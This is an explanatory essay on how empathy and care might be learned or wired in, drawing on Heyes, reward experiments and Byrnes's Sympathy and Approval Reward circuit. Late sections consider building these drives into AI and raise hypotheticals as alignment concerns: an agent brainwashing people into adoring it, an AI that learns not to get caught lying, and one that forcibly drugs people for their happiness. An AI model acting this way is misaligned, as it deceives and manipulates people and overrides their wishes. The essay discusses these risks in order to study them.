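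Empowerment could teach Ana to manage Ben's moods, but it would not make her want him to be well, since a mood she can control is useful to her whether or not he enjoys it. Cannell doesn't claim otherwise, and he thinks altruism depends partly on innate social instincts. He proposes that these instincts find the right learned concept through "correlation-guided proxy matching". In this proposal, an older part of the brain contains a crude detector that fires at roughly the same times as the relevant pattern in the cortex, and innate circuits use this correlation to connect to the right pattern. His example is sexual attraction, which might start from simple detectors for symmetry and human shape. A crude detector for sobbing could pick out "Ben is miserable" in the same way.

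Byrnes thinks Cannell is very much on the right track. They agree that care needs some innate contribution, and their remaining disagreement is largely about the number of innate social reactions. Byrnes expects about thirty and suspects that Cannell expects about five.

### Learning to feel what others feel

Learning by association doesn't require confusing oneself with others, just as a dog can learn to salivate at a bell without mistaking it for meat. In *Empathy is not in our genes*, Cecilia Heyes (2018) argues that ordinary learning of this sort builds the most basic part of human empathy, an automatic process by which people catch others' feelings. She distinguishes it from slower processes that interpret those feelings and decide what to do about them. Heyes thinks people learn the automatic process mostly in infancy, whereas many researchers assume they inherit it.

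A baby who cries hears crying and feels distress at the same time, so the sound comes to trigger the feeling, whoever makes it. Babies can't see their own faces, so they need other people's help to link expressions with feelings. Parents copy a baby's smiles and frowns, and people often react to the same event together, as football fans do when their side misses. Heyes cites research in which Western infants spent about 65% of their waking hours face to face with their caregivers. Their expressions matched about once a minute, and in 79% of cases the adult was copying the baby.

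The food tray gives Ana and Ben the same kind of lesson. They are both pleased when it moves and both annoyed when it sticks, so each sees the other show a feeling while having the same one. Rewarded cooperation could therefore teach Ana to share Ben's feelings when she sees them, even if watching football with him would have taught her as much.

Newborns tend to cry when they hear another newborn cry. Heyes thinks the details of this response favour learning, although it looks innate. Newborns respond less to the cries of older babies, which sound different from their own, and one study found that they respond most to recordings of themselves. An innate response to other people's distress should not be strongest for one's own voice. Another study found that babies cried less at their own recorded cries than at a stranger's, but they had produced those cries only 30 seconds earlier, and Heyes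 suspects that the strangers' cries were more novel. She also cites a study that tested more than 100 infants with 11 gestures at four ages and found no sign that newborns imitate faces.

The obvious objection is that twin studies find that genes contribute to differences in empathy. Heyes accepts this finding but replies that the studies' measures combine catching a feeling, understanding it and being motivated to respond, so the genes may affect something other than the catching. Her reply is fair, but it leaves room for an innate motive to respond, which Byrnes proposes. Heyes also reports finding no evidence that people learn matching feelings more easily than mismatched ones. Such a bias might still exist, and it would be a small inherited contribution of the kind she doubts.

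Heyes's article rests on a general theory that divides the mind into inherited instincts and culturally learned "gadgets". In *Instinct or gadget*, Dan Sperber complains that Heyes says little about what the environment contributes to instincts. Many instincts need experience to develop, so showing that babies need company to develop empathy would not prove that they inherit nothing specific to it.

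Even if Heyes is right, someone who catches another person's feeling may, as she says, go on to comfort them or to thwart them. Her theory does offer an answer to the problem of unlearning. The link between food and Ben's calm ends when the tray breaks, but Ana will still hear herself whenever she cries, and she will go on sharing good and bad moments with other people. However, each time Ben cries while she is all right, the link between his crying and her own distress should weaken a little. Heyes accepts that this can happen. She cites evidence that empathy declines during medical training, and a study in which doctors' brains responded less than other people's to the sight of pain after only 110 milliseconds, probably too soon for deliberate control. She concludes that callous surroundings can undermine empathy even between friends and relatives.

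### Hugs and sweets

If associations can build empathy, experimenters should be able to change it by changing what accompanies another person's feelings. Heyes relies on a 1982 experiment by Englis and colleagues in which some adults felt distress whenever they saw another person in distress, while others had a pleasant experience instead. Matched pairings increased empathic responses. After 16 mismatched pairings, people's faces and bodily reactions showed indifference, or responses the experimenters called "envious" and "sadistic". This brief training at least temporarily overrode a response people had practised for decades, which makes learned matching look both powerful and rather fragile.

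In the mid-1960s, Justin Aronfreed and Vivian Paskal tried to create in children a new attachment to someone else's joy. They sat girls of about six to eight at a box with two levers. One lever sometimes produced a sweet, and the other sometimes turned on a red light that was of no use to the child. For one group, when the light came on, an adult smiled, exclaimed excitedly and hugged the girl. In the comparison groups, the adult only showed joy or only hugged her. In the test that followed, the adult still looked delighted at the light but no longer gave hugs. Girls who had experienced joy and hugs together tended to choose the light over the sweets, while most of the others preferred the sweets.

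In the comparison groups, neither hugs nor excitement alone had the same effect, which makes the result quite impressive. The girls gave up something they wanted and got an adult's pleasure in return. But they may have hoped that the hugs would resume, and the adult was present and could be pleased with them. A hug is also a social reward, so the experiment doesn't show that food could have had the same effect. The test came straight after the training, so it doesn't show whether the effect lasted.

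In *Training Charity in Children* (1967), Elizabeth Midlarsky and James Bryan used a similar procedure, then gave the girls a chance to donate sweets anonymously to needy children. Girls who had experienced the adult's joy together with hugs donated more. They had little reason to expect hugs from children they would never meet, so the training had affected more than how they behaved toward one adult. But it probably didn't create their concern for needy children from nothing. Schoolgirls already know that other children can be sad, and most have some wish to help. A warm half-hour may have made them readier to act on that wish, and Midlarsky and Bryan measured donations while the girls still felt that warmth.

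The reward can be money instead of hugs, as in Zhang and Hackel's experiment with a cartoon character. In *Reward Association With Mental States Shapes Empathy and Prosocial Behavior*, they propose that people attach value to happiness itself and not just to a cue such as a smile, which would explain why the feeling carried over to new scenes. Wachtel reports that the researchers think this may be why empathy grows in families, classrooms and teams, where one person's success often benefits everyone, and grows less easily where one person's gain is another's loss.

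A simpler association can also affect how people treat others. *Autistic Traits Moderate the Impact of Reward Learning on Social Behaviour* reports that people who had learned a stronger link between a face and reward threw more balls to that face in a tossing game. Throwing someone a ball is friendly, but people could do it because they like a face they associate with reward, without caring about the person.

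### Help from an unexpected quarter

In *How learning shapes the empathic brain*, Hein, Engelmann and colleagues (2016) studied people who received help from a member of a group they tended to look down on. Forty men took part in Zurich, though a technical fault spoiled the data for two. Each lay in a scanner and watched a Swiss man and a man of Balkan descent receive painful shocks. People of Balkan descent are a minority often presented as a problem in Swiss public debate. The left anterior insula, a brain region active both when people are in pain and when they see others in pain, responded more to the Swiss man.

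The participants then faced 20 painful shocks of their own. Another man could cancel each shock by giving up five francs, and he did so 15 times. This helper had a Balkan name for 20 of the participants and a Swiss name for the other 18, and the procedure was otherwise the same. Afterwards, all the participants watched two new men, one from each group, receive shocks. The insula's response to the Balkan man's pain had risen among participants with a Balkan helper, but nothing had changed significantly among those with a Swiss helper.

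Hein and colleagues explain the difference by surprise. Their model uses an error-correction rule like the one that governed Ana's learning:

error = 0.3 × (outcome − expectation).

Help counts as an outcome of 54 and a refusal as 6, and each man's first expectation is his own earlier rating of the other man. If one participant rated his Balkan helper at 30 and another rated his Swiss helper at 42, the first act of help produces an error of 0.3 × 24 = 7.2 for the first man and 0.3 × 12 = 3.6 for the second. The first man's expectation rises to 37.2, so a second act of help produces an error of about 5. In the experiment, too, the brain's response to the earliest help best predicted the later change. One or two kind acts seemed to matter most, but Hein and colleagues warn against taking the exact number seriously because the group had 20 men. If Ana learns about Ben this way, most of the change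 should happen in the first few mornings.

The rise in response carried over to a man who had never helped anybody in the experiment, and the participants knew they would not meet the others afterwards, so it is hard to describe the rise as a calculated return on a favour. But all the participants already responded to other people's pain, most strongly when the victim was Swiss, so the help seems to have extended an existing response to more people. The help also showed goodwill, since another person had apparently chosen to lose money to spare them. A machine that cancelled the shocks whenever a Balkan man was in the room would have provided the same relief without the goodwill, and comparing the two would show how much relief can do alone. The main result also did not concern helping. The insula's response was correlated with higher scores on a questionnaire about concern for others (0.39),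 but many people feel for a victim and do nothing.

We don't know whether the change lasted. Hein and colleagues could not bring the men back for a second measurement because the experiment depended on actors and a cover story. They point out that learning from escaped harm can be long-lasting in therapy, which gives grounds for hope but doesn't show whether the change lasted in these men.

### Catching concern from a stranger

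People can also learn from others how much to feel, without a reward such as a meal, a hug or a cancelled shock. Zhou, Han and colleagues (2024), in *The social transmission of empathy relies on observational reinforcement learning*, showed women videos of people receiving painful shocks and asked them to rate how bad watching made them feel, from 0 to 100. In the first of four studies, 52 women then saw ratings that supposedly came from another viewer. An algorithm set these ratings consistently above the participant's own earlier ones for half the women and consistently below them for the rest.

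The women's ratings moved towards the other viewer's. The shift persisted in a final session with videos of new victims, when those ratings no longer appeared, and activity in the anterior insula had changed in the same direction. Women who had seen high ratings also offered more time to help a victim, an average of 26.1 minutes compared with 20.8 before. Those who had seen low ratings offered 26.5 minutes compared with 24.7 before, a difference that could easily be chance. Seeing low ratings therefore lowered what women said they felt but did not reduce the help they offered.

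Zhou and colleagues ran a second study, with ratings from a computer, to check whether the women were just drifting towards the last number on the screen. Participants learned to predict the computer's ratings about as well as a person's, but their own feelings followed the computer's ratings less closely. The main result held in two more studies with human ratings, including one that didn't ask participants to predict anything. Scores on questionnaires about conformity and the wish to look good did not predict who changed most.

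Still, people influenced the women more than computers did. If the women wanted to feel as a decent person would, or to share someone else's feelings, a social motive was already contributing to their learning. That motive could come from an innate liking for approval, and a questionnaire might easily miss it. The women also had feelings about the victims before they saw anyone else's rating, so the experiment changed the strength of existing feelings. Because the change was tested only within that experiment, it is unclear how much of it would have remained a month later.

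Nobody can run these experiments on people who start without social feelings, but Heyes describes a robot that had none. A human caregiver imitated the facial expressions of a robot baby, and the robot learned to associate each expression it saw with its own internal state at the time. Through these associations, it came to respond to laughter, smiles and frowns with matching expressions and internal states. But the programmers had supplied the information it used to sort faces into types, and having a matching state gave the robot no reason to respond to a frown other than by frowning back.

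## A reward computed from another's feelings

The robot baby could match a person's frown, but nothing in its design made the frown a punishment. Byrnes thinks people are born with circuitry that does this. In his proposal, the brain estimates how someone else feels and turns that estimate into reward or punishment.

### A pattern without a label

Genes can make sugar rewarding because the tongue has receptors for it. Ana has no receptor for Ben's sadness, only a learned, unlabelled pattern in her cortex. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* gives the example of a learned association that might amount to "pattern 387294 implies pattern 579823". Ana's genes date from long before she met Ben, so they can't specify which pattern means that he is sad. Byrnes calls this the symbol grounding problem.

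Knowing roughly which part of the cortex handles a kind of thought wouldn't solve the problem. You may react very differently if Jun tells you that Xiu thinks you're cute than if Jun tells you that Fang does, even though the brain builds both thoughts from the same sort of material. Learning can't make the connection unaided either, as Byrnes points out in *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 13. Symbol grounding & human social instincts*. It needs a signal that shows when a reaction was right, and the brain has no ready-made signal for "Ben is sad".

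### From Ben's tears to Ana's reward

Byrnes's solution uses Ana's own feelings. Her Steering Subsystem can't distinguish between concepts such as saxophones and debts, but it does detect pain, a racing heart and goosebumps. If the part of her brain that normally represents her own distress briefly represented Ben's, innate circuits could respond to it.

Suppose Ben walks in crying. Crude detectors in Ana's brainstem respond to his face, gait and voice, much as a spider detector responds to anything that scuttles. They turn on a signal Byrnes calls the "thinking of a conspecific" flag (a conspecific is a member of the same species). Ana looks at Ben and starts thinking about him.

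The flag also makes her stop attending to her own body for a fraction of a second. Normally, her concepts of bodily feeling have to match the signals from her body. During the lapse, they only have to fit the rest of her thoughts, which are about Ben. In this transient empathetic simulation, her concept of distress becomes active because he looks distressed, even though she is fine.

Next, a learning device that Byrnes calls a short-term predictor turns the active concept into a signal the Steering Subsystem can use. It has learned from Ana's own life that her body is usually in distress when this concept is active. This in effect labels the concept, which was one of the unlabelled entries. The predictor learns only while Ana is attending to her own body, so when Ben's tears activate the concept, her body's calm doesn't count as an error. In his exchange with Millidge, Byrnes couldn't explain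 how a brain might detect that it was simulating someone else and withhold the correction. He later proposed the flag and the lapse of attention as the explanation.

A different predictor uses what Ana sees to learn how Ben's presence usually affects *her*. If his bad moods have often meant a late breakfast, the predictor will make her tense when he comes in crying. Byrnes gives the example of a tyrannical boss, Zoe. One predictor makes her employee nervous when she approaches, while the other tracks whether Zoe herself is stressed.

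The Steering Subsystem now has the flag and a signal of distress, which together mean that somebody else seems to feel bad. Two more settings determine what follows. One records whether Ana regards the person as a friend or an enemy. The other is her own arousal, a momentary jump in alertness that reflects how much seems to be at stake. A boss and a neighbour may both be friends, but people usually react more strongly to the boss's moods. Byrnes draws the circuit as diagrams without giving an equation, but a simple version would be:

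reward = friend (+1) or enemy (−1) × arousal × how the other person seems to feel.

Suppose Ana's arousal is 0.5, and Ben's feelings go from −0.6 to +0.4 when she comforts him. His tears bring her 1 × 0.5 × (−0.6) = −0.3 and his recovery brings her 1 × 0.5 × 0.4 = +0.2, so she gains 0.5 by comforting him. As before, a meal is worth 1 and comforting him takes 0.3 in time and trouble, so she has a reason to go on after the tray breaks. The learned value of comforting him falls, but only to 0.5 instead of 0. If a neighbour roused her only to 0.1, the same change of mood would bring her 0.1, less than the 0.3 it takes, and she wouldn't comfort him. If Ben were an enemy, his tears would bring her +0.3 and his recovery −0.2, so she would want to keep him crying.

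Byrnes suggests that the friend setting rises when good feelings accompany thoughts of a person, and that those feelings can come from anything, including a meal the person provided. Months at the tray could therefore have made Ben a friend to Ana, and his happiness would then have become rewarding in itself. Cooperation would have determined whom Ana cares about, but her ability to care would have come from the innate circuit. If the friend setting also falls when the tray breaks, however, her concern still depends indirectly on food. Ben's happiness might by then please her enough to keep him a friend, but Byrnes says in *Social drives 1* that he is hazy about how the brain updates this setting.

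The simulation differs from what people usually call empathy. Ordinary empathy takes at least a second or two, often with some effort, and makes the other person's feeling one's own. If Ana shares Ben's misery, she will want to cheer him up or get away from him. A transient simulation ends before she notices it, and her brain can keep it separate from her own feelings. That separation lets her brain use the simulation for unkind reactions too. For example, a simple envy circuit could punish her whenever she is unhappy and somebody else seems happy.

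### What is known and what is guesswork

Byrnes is sure that brains contain innate detectors and short-term predictors. He feels "pretty good" about the lapse of attention, but is much less sure about how friendship and arousal shape the reward.

Neuroscience supports the general idea that small groups of cells can run innate drives. In an underfed animal, one group in the hypothalamus causes hunger, makes food rewarding, and reduces fertility and sensitivity to pain. Rodent studies have linked other hypothalamic groups to innate social behaviour. Arousal also seems to change fast enough to help compute a reward from another's feelings. The locus coeruleus, a cluster of about 30,000 neurons in the human brainstem, can raise and lower its activity within half a second.

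Nobody has found the flag or the friend setting. Byrnes guesses that the flag is in the medial preoptic hypothalamus, where many cell groups take part in social behaviour. He expects "friend" and "enemy" to be two groups of neurons that inhibit each other, as the groups for hunger and fullness do. He suggests finding the brain's innate face detector, tracing where its signals go and studying each destination. This would test his ideas, but nobody has done it yet.

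His other reasons are more indirect. If a friend admires something he has done, he feels proudest when he imagines the friend's admiration, and people often say they can't wait to see the look on someone's face. Simulated feelings would also arise automatically in the kind of brain he describes, so evolution would only have had to add a circuit that responds to them. Finally, he can't think of any other way to build most social instincts, but that argument depends on how thoroughly he has searched for alternatives. An innate reward for smiles, as in shard theory, would need a much simpler mechanism, although it would have trouble explaining why a smile becomes less rewarding once Ana knows it is false.

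### Four rewards

In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes sorts the occasions when the circuit fires into four groups, based on whether Ana sees the other person as a friend and whether that person is thinking about her.

| | The other person isn't thinking about Ana | The other person is thinking about Ana |
|---|---|---|
| **Friend** | Sympathy Reward: she wants the person to be happy | Approval Reward: she wants the person to think well of her |
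| **Enemy** | Schadenfreude Reward: she wants the person to suffer | Provocation Reward: she wants to pick a fight |

Byrnes thinks Sympathy Reward affects moral reasoning as well as everyday helping. When people consider a principle such as preventing suffering, they find some thoughts appealing and others repellent, and he believes Sympathy Reward explains much of the difference.

Approval Reward needs no extra circuit. People often get Ana's attention by looking at her or speaking to her, and at those moments they are thinking about her. Byrnes explains in *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* that Approval Reward is strongest when two people are paying attention to each other. If Ben often looks pleased just as he meets Ana's eye, her brain will learn to value "Ben is pleased with me" as well as "Ben is pleased".

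The same innate circuit can therefore produce either care or a wish to be liked, depending on when it fires. Byrnes imagines Phoebe, a woman who hardly reacts to people at the edge of her vision or to voices across a room, but reacts strongly when somebody looks her in the eye. She would grow up with a strong desire to be admired and rather little compassion. He guesses that people with low arousal, such as thrill-seekers, have the same tendency, but he hasn't checked. He attributes sociopathy largely to weakness in both rewards, and in *6 reasons* he attributes some sociopaths' desire for dominance to a separate drive.

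Byrnes now thinks that how much people crave someone's approval depends on how much seems to be at stake, provided they don't see that person as an enemy. His nine-year-old son longed to impress his parents but hardly cared that a four-year-old visitor idolised him. Byrnes used to think the craving was proportional to how much people admire the person giving the approval.

Approval Reward leads people to seek credit, avoid blame and follow the norms of those who matter to them. Ana can also get a faint version of it by imagining how Ben would see her if he were there. Byrnes wouldn't be surprised if some people did this 10,000 times a day, mostly without noticing, and he thinks people sometimes call the resulting feeling pride. Similarly, in a university news article by Estrada, the psychologist Daniel Sznycer calls pride "an internal reward" that draws people towards acts that others will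 value. His co-author Leda Cosmides adds that people need to anticipate what brings approval, not just discover it afterwards. This fits Byrnes's account of imagined approval, though it doesn't show which circuit produces the reward.

Parents rely on such instincts when they teach children to say "please" and not to hit. *Endogenous alignment*, a post that endorses Byrnes's approach, argues that parents' rewards and punishments work because children already have many instincts that make them teachable. If so, the fact that praise helps children become kind is poor evidence that reward could make a learner without those instincts kind.

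Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward are hard to tell apart in daily life. People often feel better after relieving someone's suffering than they did before they noticed it. Byrnes attributes the extra pleasure to Approval Reward, since Sympathy Reward makes helping feel like relief. By the formula above, though, Ana would also get some Sympathy Reward if Ben ended up cheerful rather than just calm.

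### The spider behind the sofa

Ben has been in the room so far, but people also worry about friends who are far away. Byrnes explains this with a spider. Seeing a big spider is bad, and so is having good reason to believe that one is lurking out of sight. Genes can build a detector for the visible spider because it produces a recognisable pattern of shape and movement, but not for the hidden one, which produces no pattern. The only link between the two situations is that thoughts about them share many concepts.

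A brain could use this link after the reward signal, when it learns how good or bad situations are. It would then expect a hidden spider to be bad because a visible one was. But hidden spiders would trigger no punishment, so the brain would soon learn that they are fine, and a person who saw a spider could feel better by closing their eyes.

Byrnes thinks brains also generalise before the reward signal is produced. A predictor learns which thoughts go with spiders and can then trigger the innate alarm itself, so just believing a spider is behind the sofa brings real punishment. The brain doesn't unlearn that hidden spiders are bad, because that lesson stays accurate.

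Suppose Ana keeps hearing that Ben is miserable at home. Her learned value for "Ben is miserable" starts at −0.3, the reward she gets when she sees him cry. If the news brings no punishment, the error-correction rule moves the value a tenth of the way to 0 each time, and after seven reports it is about −0.14. If the thought of Ben sets off the whole circuit and produces a reward of −0.3 again, the error is 0 and the value doesn't change. Thinking of him probably affects her less than seeing him, so the value may settle somewhere in between. It still wouldn't vanish, whereas Byrnes expects ordinary spillover to vanish.

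In *Value Internalization*, Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024) simulated a similar arrangement. A caregiver's feedback trains part of the learner to produce its own social rewards, which replace the caregiver's when the caregiver is gone. Agents with this internal source of reward didn't unlearn what the caregiver had taught them. But the design can preserve whatever behaviour the caregiver rewards, which may or may not include care for the caregiver or anyone else.

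### How sympathy goes wrong

Ben's suffering is unpleasant for Ana, so she has a motive to relieve it, but also a motive to stop the circuit from firing. Byrnes describes several ways to stop it, each of which changes a different part of the calculation. Ana can avoid thinking about Ben, or think of him as a machine or a set of deformities, so that the flag stays off. She can decide that he is an enemy, which reverses the sign, or that he doesn't matter, which lowers her arousal. She can also persuade herself that he is fine.

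Any of these can happen by accident, but each also brings relief, so people have an incentive to make it happen. Byrnes expects people to look away from suffering and to find reasons to see the victims as less than human. He thinks the same drive that makes Ana comfort Ben could also help her ignore a slave.

The flag can also come on when it shouldn't. Byrnes gives the example of spending effort on the welfare of teddy bears, and he puts Blake Lemoine's attempt to help the Google chatbot LaMDA in the same category. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he speculates that realistic images seemed alive to adults in the ancient Near East until some time between 1300 and 800 BC, which might explain why Mesopotamians fed and dressed their idols and took them to visit other idols. Opinions can also change what triggers the flag. Someone who regards bees as automatons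 may start to care about them after reading an essay, or after their friends do.

Even when Ana's sympathy is directed at the right target, it responds to how Ben seems to feel rather than what he wants. It would give her some motive to slip a perfect antidepressant into his drink, or to put him in a machine that simulated a blissful life, even if he objected. Byrnes sees the same motive in the history of lobotomies. He thinks Approval Reward usually prevents such things, since Ben would be furious. But he fears that a powerful agent driven by Sympathy Reward alone might strap everybody to tables and put them on heroin drips. Ana could also do smaller harms, such as making Ben feel better today in a way that causes worse trouble next month, or giving in whenever he pretended to cry.

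*The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis* suggests an alternative that might avoid some of this. It proposes that people constantly simulate one another and enjoy doing what others, even strangers, would prefer. The pleasure of dancing together is one of its examples. An agent with that drive would have a direct reason to leave Ben's drink alone. On Byrnes's account, however, such a drive is hard to build in, because innate circuits can detect feelings but not the content of a preference. Ana's Steering Subsystem might register that Ben would be disappointed, but not that he objected to being drugged.

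### Ben's relief or Ana's own

If sympathy works by punishing Ana, perhaps all she wants is for the punishment to stop. Psychologists have tried to test this by giving people an easy way to leave. If desires form around whatever was in mind just before a reward, as Byrnes holds, Ana could end up wanting both Ben's happiness and her own relief. When Ben cheers up, she is thinking about him being happy, so she comes to want that, but if she looks away and feels better, her brain reinforces looking away.

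The two desires would lead to different choices. Someone who wants Ben to be well would refuse a pill that made her forget his misery, because he would still be miserable. But people seldom think about avoidance so clearly, and Ana may just notice that she hasn't called him lately.

Byrnes finds it unsurprising that people turn away from suffering, and wonders why they don't always do so. Part of his answer is Approval Reward, which makes it pleasant to imagine being an obviously compassionate person. Anxiety can also force attention back to the sufferer, and love and a general drive to think about other people may help. If he is right, Sympathy Reward gives Ana a reason to care about Ben, but other drives often have to keep her attention on him long enough for her to act on it.

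### A theory with many gears

In the comments under *Social drives 1*, Zarncke raised cases that don't fit neatly into the table. A friend wins an award, and you envy him although he isn't an enemy. You feel compassion for a wounded enemy soldier. Someone helps you, and you feel indebted without enjoying their good opinion. People also report guilt over things they are confident nobody will ever discover.

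Byrnes had an answer for each case. He no longer considers envy a social instinct, and thinks seeing Sally drink juice is frustrating for the same reason as opening a lunch bag that usually contains juice and finding none. He thinks the friend setting can change within a second or two as attention moves, so a person can deplore Genghis Khan's massacres in the first half of a sentence and admire his leadership in the second. A wounded soldier could change from enemy to friend in the same way. Gratitude may arise because the helper has become a friend whose happiness matters, or because it would hurt if the helper regretted helping. A person who is sure that nobody will find out can still feel some of the dread of discovery.

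Zarncke found these answers sensible but thought Byrnes was adding mechanisms to the model as he went. He couldn't tell whether the answers came from one consistent theory or were just plausible suggestions. One study he cited found that people felt more grateful to helpers who seemed benevolent, but no more indebted to them. That result might fit Byrnes's two routes to returning a favour, but it would also fit many other theories.

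He also proposed experiments, such as using sensors on the cheek and brow to test whether admiration and condemnation of the same person alternate or occur together, and checking whether stage fright grows with the number of faces looking at the speaker. Byrnes doubted that such experiments would be worth doing. He could say that eye contact causes stage fright if anxious speakers looked at the audience more, or that they were avoiding eye contact if they looked less. He added that an experiment can favour one hypothesis over another, but he finds it hard enough to produce a single hypothesis that fits everything known about brains, evolution and daily life. He granted that much of his reply was early brainstorming in which he had little confidence.

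Byrnes's admission supports Zarncke's complaint. If Byrnes could explain either result of an experiment on stage fright, the theory gains little support from also explaining envy, guilt and dehumanisation. Its claims about anatomy are firmer, such as the claim that two groups of cells inhibit each other, and a search of the hypothalamus could show that they are wrong. Until someone does that search, the best argument for the circuit is that it solves the labelling problem and explains how concern could survive without food.

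### Kindness when nobody can object

Approval Reward is supposed to keep sympathy from overriding people's wishes, but it may depend on the possibility of disapproval. Byrnes discusses this problem in his 2026 notes because he is thinking about building both sympathy and Approval Reward into an AI that could become far more powerful than any human. He went back and forth for a long time, and he presents the arguments as a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist.

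The pessimist points out that an agent with enough power could get approval by brainwashing people into adoring it. Byrnes also says that when he is tempted to lie, he pictures himself being caught and feels ashamed. An agent clever enough to rule out getting caught might not picture this, so shame might not restrain it. On this view, Approval Reward produces little more than cooperation among people who can shame one another, and Ana would be honest with Ben only as long as he might find her out.

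The optimist replies that people also care how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character, and nobody with that motive tries to brainwash the character. Byrnes then examines his own honesty more closely. He worries about being caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't mind, but he will happily annoy people by disagreeing in public if he is confident he's right. Fear of disapproval doesn't explain this pattern very well. He concludes that he takes pride in being honest and correct and dreads falling short, even in private.

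But pride may need other people to sustain it. The pessimist observes that people often start to behave erratically or badly when they are isolated or have unchecked power. The optimist mentions Lee Kuan Yew, who held great power in Singapore for 30 years and, in Byrnes's opinion, stayed fairly sane and humble. One statesman is weak evidence, especially one whose power was not absolute. Byrnes concludes that some virtuous motives can survive extreme differences in power, but only if they form in the right way.

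Byrnes illustrates how such motives might form with Bob, a man who becomes proud of being a wine connoisseur. Bob may have taken up wine because people he admires think highly of it. Or he may have loved the taste first, then come to admire others who shared his enthusiasm and taken pride in being like them. Byrnes trusts the motive more when love of the thing itself comes first. An agent that starts from a particular person's approval will probably learn to seem honest before it learns to be honest, like the AI that first learns not to get caught. Adam Smith, quoted in Theriault, Young and Barrett (2021), drew a similar line. He wrote that one desire could only make people wish to appear fit for society, and that another was needed to make them anxious to be "really fit".

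Byrnes thinks compassion can become a source of pride, much as Bob's love of wine did. People learn from experience that compassionate friends are good to have, so they come to admire compassion and then take pride in showing it. If so, the rewards of living with kind people could strengthen Ana's own kindness. However, Byrnes is still unsure how liking a trait in others turns into pride in having it oneself, and this account again relies on Approval Reward.

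He also worries about the balance between the two rewards. A very strong Sympathy Reward would lead to the heroin drips, and a very weak one would do nothing. He infers that some strength in between should have an effect without overriding everything else. His pessimist accepts this, though not as a conclusive argument, and complains that nobody knows the right setting.

### Whether to keep updating

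The same choice between too much learning and too little arises with the predictors behind these rewards. Byrnes now calls it the visceral reaction updating dilemma because it concerns when the brain should produce an innate response, such as distress at a friend's pain.

Suppose Ana's brain keeps adjusting its response based on the faces and voices around her. If Ben starts wearing a device that makes him look cheerful all day, her response will gradually come to match how he looks instead of how he feels. New technology can separate any such signal from what it used to indicate. If her brain stops adjusting when she is 20, the device can't retrain it. But the world and her understanding of it will keep changing, and reactions that once matched Ben's feelings may no longer do so.

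Byrnes finds both options intuitively unacceptable. He noticed that he kept rejecting one plan because of the first problem and the next because of the second. He now regards the dilemma as a fact of life that would exist even if nobody could build such an AI. He tentatively prefers to keep updating, as people mostly do, and hopes that an agent with foresight would deliberately protect the values it considered important.

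He has also corrected his earlier view of the man who refuses to let a planet of happy aliens die for a bubble tea. *Perils* connected this kind of decency with a pause in learning. He now thinks that a pause alone produces phobias and risk aversion, and that the man is decent because his reward depends on whether he believes the aliens are happy. Likewise, if Ana's brain just stopped learning after months of food rewards, she might dislike Ben's tears for the rest of her life, as some people fear spiders, without caring how he felt.

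## How to tell care from instrumental cooperation

Suppose a friend of Ben's wants to know whether Ana cares about him. The friend can't look inside her head, but can change her circumstances and watch what she does. To decide what to change, it helps to write down what she might be aiming at:

Ana's aim = her own payoff + w × Ben's welfare.

Her own payoff is everything she gets for herself, including food, a good reputation and relief from her own distress, minus the trouble she takes. It doesn't include pleasure that she feels only because she wanted Ben to recover. The number w is the weight she gives to Ben's welfare for its own sake. A planner who wants only food has a w of 0, and one who values Ben's gains as much as her own has a w of 1. If Ana wanted Ben to suffer, w would be negative.

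Ben's welfare can also affect Ana's payoff. When he feels better he pulls, which lets her eat. Other effects come through his gratitude, the opinion of people who see her help, and her discomfort at seeing him cry. Ana cares about Ben if w stays above zero even when his welfare can't affect her payoff in any of these ways.

### Why one kind act reveals so little

Let comforting Ben take 0.3 in time and trouble and raise his welfare by 1. Let r be the value of the food and goodwill it brings Ana, and s the value of the relief she feels when he stops crying. She comforts him if

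r + s + w > 0.3.

If the food is worth 0.9, she comforts him even when s and w are both 0. If there is no food and no relief but w is 0.5, she also comforts him. Someone who sees her comfort him once learns only that the sum is more than 0.3.

Batson and Shaw (1991), in *Evidence for Altruism*, compare inferring a motive from a single behavior to solving one equation with two unknowns. In their example, music-loving Suzie is unusually attentive one morning to Frank, a well-off colleague. Frank can't tell whether she likes him or hopes he will take her to a concert. After lunch she finds two tickets from her father in her mail, and she walks coolly past Frank to invite John. Her choice showed that she had been after the concert, since she could now go without Frank.

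The friend can do the same with Ana by setting r and s to zero. Ana will then comfort Ben only if w is above 0.3. A refusal wouldn't prove that she doesn't care, because w might be 0.2, which is too little to outweigh a tedious morning. The friend could estimate w by making the help easier or harder and finding the point at which Ana stops helping.

Another approach is to see how Ana reacts when someone else helps Ben. Suppose his sister comforts him just as well as Ana would. If Ana cares about him, she has what she wanted and can leave, but if she wanted the credit, she will be disappointed. So a caring person doesn't always help, and someone who insists on being the helper may care less than someone who is glad to see another person do it.

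The formula leaves out moral rules. If Ana sits with Ben only because she thinks it is wrong to abandon a workmate, she would pass many tests of care even though her w is 0.

### Cutting the paths

The simplest test is how someone behaves after the last round of cooperation. Suppose the tray will be taken away tomorrow, Ana and Ben have eaten their last meal from it, and Ben is upset. If Ana was kind only because future meals depended on it, she no longer has that reason to comfort him. But if other workmates are around, she may still comfort him so that one of them will want her as a partner.

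Anonymity removes that reason if Ana believes nobody will ever learn what she did. But Ben still pulls better when he is cheerful, so the friend has to combine anonymity with a last round or a similar change. Even then, Ana may help out of habit, to avoid feeling guilty, or because she can't bear the sound of crying.

Giving Ana power over Ben tests a different motive, fear of retaliation. Suppose she becomes the foreman and can make him pull regardless of his mood. She no longer needs his goodwill, and he can't punish her for neglecting him. If she still comforts him, fear of retaliation isn't the reason, unless she expects to lose her position one day and wants him to remember her kindly.

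Ben could also become useless to Ana, for instance through a permanent injury, so that his welfare no longer affects her meals. This is a better test than a bad back that might mend, because a patient planner would look after a partner who was likely to recover. Ana might still help Ben to relieve her own distress, or to protect her reputation, since people notice how others treat the injured.

To test whether Ana only wants to relieve her own distress, the friend can give her an easy way to stop seeing Ben suffer. If all she wants is to feel better, walking out works as well as comforting him and takes less trouble. *Social drives 1* predicts that people will often look away. Leaving isn't proof of indifference, though. Persson and Savulescu (2017), in *The Moral Importance of Reflective Empathy*, accept that people who feel for a sufferer they can't help may move to where they can't see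 the suffering. The test works only if Ana could help and leaves anyway. If she stays, it might be because she would keep thinking about Ben in the next room and leaving would bring her little relief.

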